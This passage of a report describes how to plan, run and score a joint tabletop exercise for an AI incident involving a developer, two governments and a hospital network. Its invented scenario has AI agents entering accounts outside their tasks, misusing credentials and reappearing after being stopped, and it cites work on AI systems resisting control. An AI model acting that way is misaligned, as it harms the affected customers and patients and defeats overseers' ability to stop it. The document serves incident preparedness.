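- six from the developer: its incident manager, head of monitoring, an engineer who can suspend the model, a lawyer, a press officer and a senior executive;
- five from Country A's government: the incident coordinator, an adviser from its AI testing institute, a police investigator, a lawyer and a press officer;
- five from Country B's government: a cyber-security duty officer, a senior health official, a police investigator, a lawyer and a press officer;
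- four from the hospital network: its chief medical officer, head of network security, operations director and a nurse who manages admissions;
- four from other companies: a bank, a logistics company, a cloud provider and the reseller that sold the software to the hospitals.

If 24 people shared three hours of play in a single room, each would have seven and a half minutes to speak. Separate rooms allow several conversations at once, but the organisers need an evaluator in each room to follow them.

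HSEEP recommends a written agreement on how far each organisation will take part. The agreement should name the roles the developer will send, because a company that sends only its press officer and a lawyer can't show how it would suspend a model. The agreement should also commit the developer to following its real procedures.

### Who writes the scenario?

The developer should help write the scenario but not control it. Its engineers know what their logs would record and how quickly they could stop an agent. Without their advice, the organisers might invent an impossible event, and the players could dismiss any uncomfortable result. But a developer that writes the whole scenario can leave out its own weak points, perhaps without meaning to, since people tend to imagine the failures they have already prepared for.

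HSEEP is a useful starting point. Planners are normally not players, and they keep the scenario secret from the players. The manual allows people to do both jobs when an organisation is short of staff, provided they reveal nothing sensitive. A developer with thousands of employees does not need this exception.

In the invented exercise, an outside organiser makes the final decisions. One engineer from the developer joins the planning team and does not play. She can correct technical mistakes, but she can remove an inject only by explaining to the organiser why the event could not happen. The organiser keeps a list of her objections, which the outside observers can read. At least two injects remain secret from her as well. The same limits apply to the government officials who wrote the draft plan.

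Potential victims should also help design the exercise. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) summarises a paper which argues that designers usually make problems too tidy and proposes that participants bring unsolved problems of their own. An organiser could ask the hospital network which hour of the week it would least like to lose the model, and start the incident then.

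### Antitrust, liability and trade secrets

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on or tell one another. Two developers that discuss how to warn hospitals are unlikely to break it, but they could get into trouble by exchanging prices or planned release dates. They would need careful legal advice before agreeing to suspend their models together. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 law on sharing such information includes an antitrust exemption, but it covers only cyber-security purposes and lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing the law.

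Organisers can reduce the antitrust risk with a written agenda and a competition lawyer who has the authority to stop a conversation. In the invented exercise, only one developer takes part and the controllers play its rival. This avoids most of the antitrust problem, but the organisers then learn nothing about how a real rival would behave.

Liability is harder to deal with. An after-action report that describes a fault could help anyone who later sues the developer over it. A company can ask its lawyers to run the exercise in the hope that legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, will cover the report, but courts do not always accept this. In 2020, an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to people suing the bank, because it would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Sharing a report with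 the government can also weaken a claim of privilege.

A developer can't avoid liability simply by refusing to take part, since a court might ask why it never tested an obvious danger. Its best protection is to quickly correct any fault the exercise reveals and keep a record of the correction. Legislators could encourage candour by barring exercise notes from lawsuits while still allowing evidence about real incidents. Without such a rule, some lawyers will reasonably advise participants to say as little as possible.

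Trade secrets are a more practical problem. The law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, so the developer won't want to explain its monitoring system to a bank and a cloud provider unless they have signed confidentiality agreements. Using a fictional model with invented figures solves this, but then nobody learns whether the developer could answer the government's questions from its real logs. As a compromise, an outside evaluator could watch privately while the developer searches its real logs for customers that meet a harmless test condition. The other participants would hear only how long the search took.

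### Four hours of play

The invented exercise lasts four hours, with a 15-minute briefing, three hours of play and a 45-minute debrief. Under HSEEP, each entry on the list of injects includes its time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and objective. The organisers can cut any inject that serves no objective. The simplified list below shows the 12 decisions and who is expected to make each one under the draft plan. Before the last inject, the controllers move the fictional clock forward to the next morning.

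| Time | Inject | Decision | Expected owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | A bank in Country A reports that an agent has entered accounts outside its task | Declare an incident | Developer's incident manager |
| 0:25 | Monitoring shows the same behaviour at 40 customers | Stop the agents already identified | Developer's incident manager |
| 0:40 | An engineer proposes a repair that would erase recent logs | Preserve the logs | Developer's head of monitoring |
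| 0:55 | Eleven of the 40 customers turn out to be in Country B | Tell Country B's government | Country A's incident coordinator |
| 1:05 | The logistics company learns that an agent has misused its credentials | Cancel those credentials | Logistics company's head of security |
| 1:20 | Agents reappear at other customers, and the developer can't confirm that all have stopped | Suspend the model for everyone | Developer's incident manager |
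| 1:35 | The hospitals hear that a suspension is possible; moving to paper would take them 60 minutes | Decide how much notice they get | Country B's senior health official |
| 1:50 | Admissions slow down as hospital staff move to paper | Send some patients elsewhere | Hospital network's chief medical officer |
| 2:05 | A journalist asks how many customers are affected | Warn the public | Country A's incident coordinator |
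| 2:25 | Police in both countries ask for the logs | Decide what to hand over | Developer's lawyer |
| 2:45 | A rival developer sees similar behaviour in its own agents | Warn other developers | Adviser from Country A's AI testing institute |
| 3:00 | The developer says that it has fixed the fault | Restart the model | Country A's incident coordinator |

The controllers have to decide how much to help. Vykopal and colleagues describe a study that divides facilitators' mistakes into errors of commission and omission. In the invented exercise, a controller who hints that someone should call Country B makes an error of commission, because the hint hides the fault. A controller who lets the hospitals believe that the model is already off makes an error of omission, because the players then respond to the wrong emergency.

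If players fail to do something the rest of the exercise depends on, the controllers use a reserve inject, such as a call from Country B asking what is going on. The evaluators record the failure, and play continues. If players do something earlier than expected, the evaluators note the time and let them carry on.

### Scoring the decisions

After each inject, the senior player from each organisation writes down, without consulting the others, whether their organisation is making the decision. A decision has a single owner if exactly one organisation claims it. Being asked this may prompt players to think about ownership earlier than they would in a real incident, so the score could be too favourable.

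In the first run, the developer and Country A's coordinator both claim three decisions: suspending the model, warning the public and restarting the model. Nobody claims responsibility for telling Country B or notifying hospitals. The developer and Country A's government each assume the other has told Country B, and the health official thinks notifying hospitals is a technical matter for the developer. Five of the 12 decisions, or 42 percent, therefore have no single owner.

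The percentage gives every decision equal weight, although a dispute over suspension could do far more damage than one over a press statement. An organisation may also be the only one to claim a decision that it has no legal power to make. The evaluators should therefore compare each claim with the expected owner and ask the lawyers which legal power supports it. Two organisations can both claim the decision to suspend the model without causing harm if either may stop it alone. In this run the overlap is harmful because the developer waits for the coordinator's approval and the coordinator wants to wait for the hospitals.

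Ownership is only one part of performance. Vykopal and colleagues describe an assessment method in which observers record timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness. Evaluators could apply all five here by recording how many minutes the suspension took, whether the developer counted the affected customers correctly, whether its warning gave the hospitals the information they needed, how many of the 40 customers received a warning, and how much legitimate work the suspension stopped.

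Some scores look precise but measure the wrong thing. Hays and White propose rating a team from one to ten on skills, knowledge, resources, cohesion, adaptability and experience, then dividing the total by 60. In their example, an established team totals 50 and a new one 28, so their scores differ by 0.37. Such ratings might help a manager decide which team needs training, but a team of highly qualified engineers could score well without knowing who has the authority to suspend the model.

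### Changing one rule

HSEEP recommends looking for the root cause of a fault by repeatedly asking why it happened. In the invented exercise, the dispute over suspension turns out to come from the wording of the draft plan, which required the developer to suspend the model "in consultation with" the government. The developer's lawyer and the coordinator thought this meant getting the government's approval, but the developer's incident manager thought it meant a phone call.

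*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests a way to remove the ambiguity. For accidental losses of control, it recommends "circuit-breakers", automatic measures that people arrange in advance and can quickly reverse, like a halt in stock-market trading. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, it recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures that officials authorise and check. The paper is about catastrophes much larger than the invented incident, but the idea of an automatic trigger works on a smaller scale too.

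The players can't tell at 1:20 whether the agents are resisting control or just malfunctioning, so the organisers choose a trigger that doesn't depend on the answer. Under the new rule, the developer suspends the model without waiting for anyone if it cannot confirm within 30 minutes that every affected agent has stopped. The same 24 players repeat the exercise a month later, with the same injects and no other change to the plan.

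| Measure | First run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions without a single owner | 5 of 12 (42%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Time from the agents' reappearance to suspension | 80 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time before Country B's government hears | 40 minutes, from its own hospitals | 10 minutes, from Country A |
| Notice for hospitals that need 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 15 minutes |

The new rule seems to help, but the improvement may come from practice alone. Two more decisions have a single owner in the rerun: suspending the model and telling Country B. The rule covers only suspension. Country A's coordinator probably remembered to call Country B because everyone had discussed the mistake in the debrief. The players also knew that an argument about suspension was coming and might have settled it faster even under the old rule.

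Chance is another possible explanation. The two runs had eight failures across 24 decisions. If those failures had fallen at random between the runs, the first run would have had five or more about a third of the time. This calculation is rough because decisions made by the same people are not independent, but it shows that one rerun can prove little.

A better test needs more groups, with some playing twice under the old rule and similar ones receiving the new rule before their second run. Suppose the first set improves from an average of five failures to four, and the second from five to three. Practice would then explain one of the two failures avoided by the second set, and the new rule the other. Organisers who can't run that many groups could at least give the new rule to players who have not seen the scenario.

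The last row of the table shows why the exercise shouldn't be judged by one number. The new rule stops the agents 50 minutes sooner, but the hospitals lose the model 45 minutes before they are ready. In the first run, the hospitals happened to have enough time because of the argument. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to authorise drastic containment if they know that society can cope with it. Here, that means helping the hospitals switch to paper faster before anyone adopts the rule.

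### Do exercises improve performance?

Researchers have much stronger evidence that people learn from exercises than that organisations respond better to real emergencies afterwards. Many use the Kirkpatrick model, which divides the effects of training into four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. For the invented exercise, these would be whether the players found it useful, whether they know who can suspend the model, whether they act on that knowledge in a real incident, and whether fewer patients come to harm.

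*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of tabletop exercises for incidents with many casualties. Only one was a randomised trial. Ten studies measured reactions and ten measured learning, but only two measured later behaviour and three measured results. Some studies measured more than one of these. Eight assessed performance during the exercise itself, which the review treats as a separate category. The ownership score in the invented exercise belongs in that category, so even a perfect score would not prove that the players would do well in a real incident.

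Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, describe the effect of exercises on performance in real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research. Of the 15 studies they reviewed, ten evaluated a single exercise, and only six reported enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Many of the studies relied partly on the reflections of the exercise's developers, who had an interest in its success.

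*Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) is more favourable. It examined 29 papers and concluded that there was "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and response, but it also called for more rigorous evaluation. Questionnaires were among the most common methods in the studies it reviewed, and this evidence is too weak to remove all doubt about whether exercises improve real responses.

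The two review teams also disagree about what counts as a good study. Mahdi and colleagues rated 24 of their 29 papers as good. A 2017 study by Obaid and colleagues seems to appear in both reviews. Mahdi and colleagues gave it eight points out of ten, but Chambers and colleagues did not include it among the six studies that met more than half of their criteria. The teams used different checklists, so a favourable rating is of little use unless readers know what the checklist measured.

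There is some direct evidence that practice teaches people more than instruction does. *Training Nurses for Disasters* describes a study in which Ghahremani and colleagues compared simulation with traditional workshops for 40 nursing students preparing for a bioterrorist attack. Both groups improved, but the simulation group retained more knowledge and had better practical skills. This is encouraging for training individuals, but it doesn't show whether a developer and two governments would coordinate better after a joint exercise, because each student could improve without anyone else changing a procedure.

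Research on cyber-security tabletops, the closest field to AI exercises, is even more limited. Vykopal and colleagues found 140 candidate papers and kept 14 for detailed review. Only three dealt with assessing the people involved. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none of those six reported a specific research method.

Large emergencies are too rare to give researchers many fair comparisons, so this evidence does not show that exercises fail. For now, organisers can better justify exercises as a way to find faults and train people than as a way to improve the response to a real emergency.

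AI developers could help to produce better evidence on whether exercises work. The number of agents that escaped from tests in 2026 suggests that researchers would not have to wait decades for real events. A developer could choose at random which of its on-call teams practise first, then compare how quickly each team escalates later alerts. Those times would not measure harm directly, but they would at least come from real work.

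### Language models as simulated players

Organisers can use language models to repeat an exercise many times quickly. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built a program called Snow Globe in which models can play a game, run it and analyse the results. One of their tests used HAIWIRE, a public tabletop exercise in which players draw a random AI incident and respond to random injects. The simulation took less than a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small group of people.

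This test could not have found the main faults in the invented exercise. A single simulated player represented the whole group, so two organisations could never claim the same decision. Snow Globe can also simulate teams, but a leader combines the members' answers into one response. This is efficient for playing a game but can hide the disagreement that an organiser wants to find.

In another test, models played the leaders of two fictional countries disputing a province. Hogan and Brennen ran it 20 times for each combination of personalities. War broke out once when both leaders were "doves", four times when one was a "hawk", and 14 times when both were. The difference between one and four wars could easily be due to chance, but the 14 wars between two hawks are unlikely to be.

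Hogan and Brennen see this as evidence that repeated games can reveal how personalities affect outcomes, although they warn against trusting the exact probabilities. A simpler interpretation is that the models largely followed their instructions, which told the doves to avoid war at all costs and the hawks to pursue their aims even if this required starting a war. Following instructions is useful in a simulator, but it is not evidence about how real leaders behave.

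Hays and White propose using language models instead to facilitate exercises and write scenarios. An engineer could use one to run a short weekly exercise on the system she looks after, without involving other departments. This could be good training for individuals. The paper gives sample prompts and answers but does not test whether anyone performs better afterwards.

Both papers date from 2024, and today's models would give much more convincing answers. The main problem remains that a model playing the developer's lawyer cannot show whether the real lawyer has the authority to release logs at 2 a.m., or would be willing to. If the same model plays all 24 roles, their agreement may also reflect that model's tendencies rather than 24 separate judgements.

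Organisers should therefore use simulated players mainly before the exercise. A model could play through the 12 injects many times to find confusing messages or an obvious way for players to avoid a decision. During play, it could write the journalist's questions or complaints from other customers. It should not replace an organisation whose authority or willingness to act is part of the test. Using a company's model could also breach confidentiality, because the scenario might describe weaknesses at that company. Snow Globe can run a small model on an ordinary gaming laptop, which avoids sending the scenario to anyone.

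Before trusting simulated players further, organisers could ask them to predict who will claim each decision and compare the predictions with a real session. Overall accuracy can be misleading. In the first run of the invented exercise, a model that predicted one owner for every decision would be right seven times out of 12 but would miss all five faults.

### Corrections and publication

Under HSEEP, participants track the corrections in the improvement plan until they are complete. In the manual's example of a correction, a city plans a seminar to clear up confusion about who does what after a hazardous spill, and sets dates for the arrangements. The city could complete this correction by holding the seminar on time and still leave everyone just as confused, so a good correction also describes the result that somebody will test.

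The invented exercise could lead to the following list.

| Fault | Correction | Owner | Due | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody decides how much notice the hospitals get | Developer warns them as soon as the 30-minute limit starts to run | Developer's incident manager | 30 days | Timed message to the hospitals' night staff |
| Hospitals need 60 minutes to move to paper | Cut this to 30 minutes | Hospital network's operations director | 90 days | Night drill on two wards |
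| Country B's government hears late | Country A's duty officer rings within 15 minutes | Country A's incident coordinator | 30 days | Unannounced call |
| Two organisations claim the public warning | Coordinator approves figures before anyone publishes them | Country A's press officer | 30 days | New invented press leak |
| Two organisations claim the restart | Written agreement gives the decision to the coordinator | Developer's lawyer | 60 days | New players repeat the last inject |

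Under HSEEP, each organisation manages its own corrections and reports to its own leaders. This is less reliable in a joint exercise, because nobody is in charge of all of the participants: the developer, the hospitals and two governments. They should appoint one person to keep the shared list of corrections and publish its status every three months. The list should show separately which corrections have been started, finished and successfully retested. The British government did not clearly separate these stages after Exercise Cygnus.

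Publishing the full after-action report would let outsiders check the organisers' conclusions, but it could expose weaknesses before anyone has fixed them and make players less frank. Keeping everything secret avoids both problems but makes it easy to forget the corrections. Organisers can publish the objectives, the scores and the number of unfinished corrections without identifying individual players or describing a technical weakness. They should set a date for reviewing whether to release the rest.

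Any joint exercise whose organisers want to claim that they have tested a plan should meet five minimum standards:

- The organisers write measurable objectives before they write the scenario.
- At least two outside observers can enter every room and read every exercise message. They do not work for any participant.
- The organisers publish a summary within three months, including any objectives that the players missed.
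- Every correction has one named owner and a due date.
- The organisers retest the corrections within a year.

These standards are a judgement based on the failures of earlier exercises, since no study has compared exercises that meet them with those that do not. The retest should include some people who did not play the first time. If newcomers can use the corrected plan as well as the original players do, the improvement probably does not depend on having seen the scenario.
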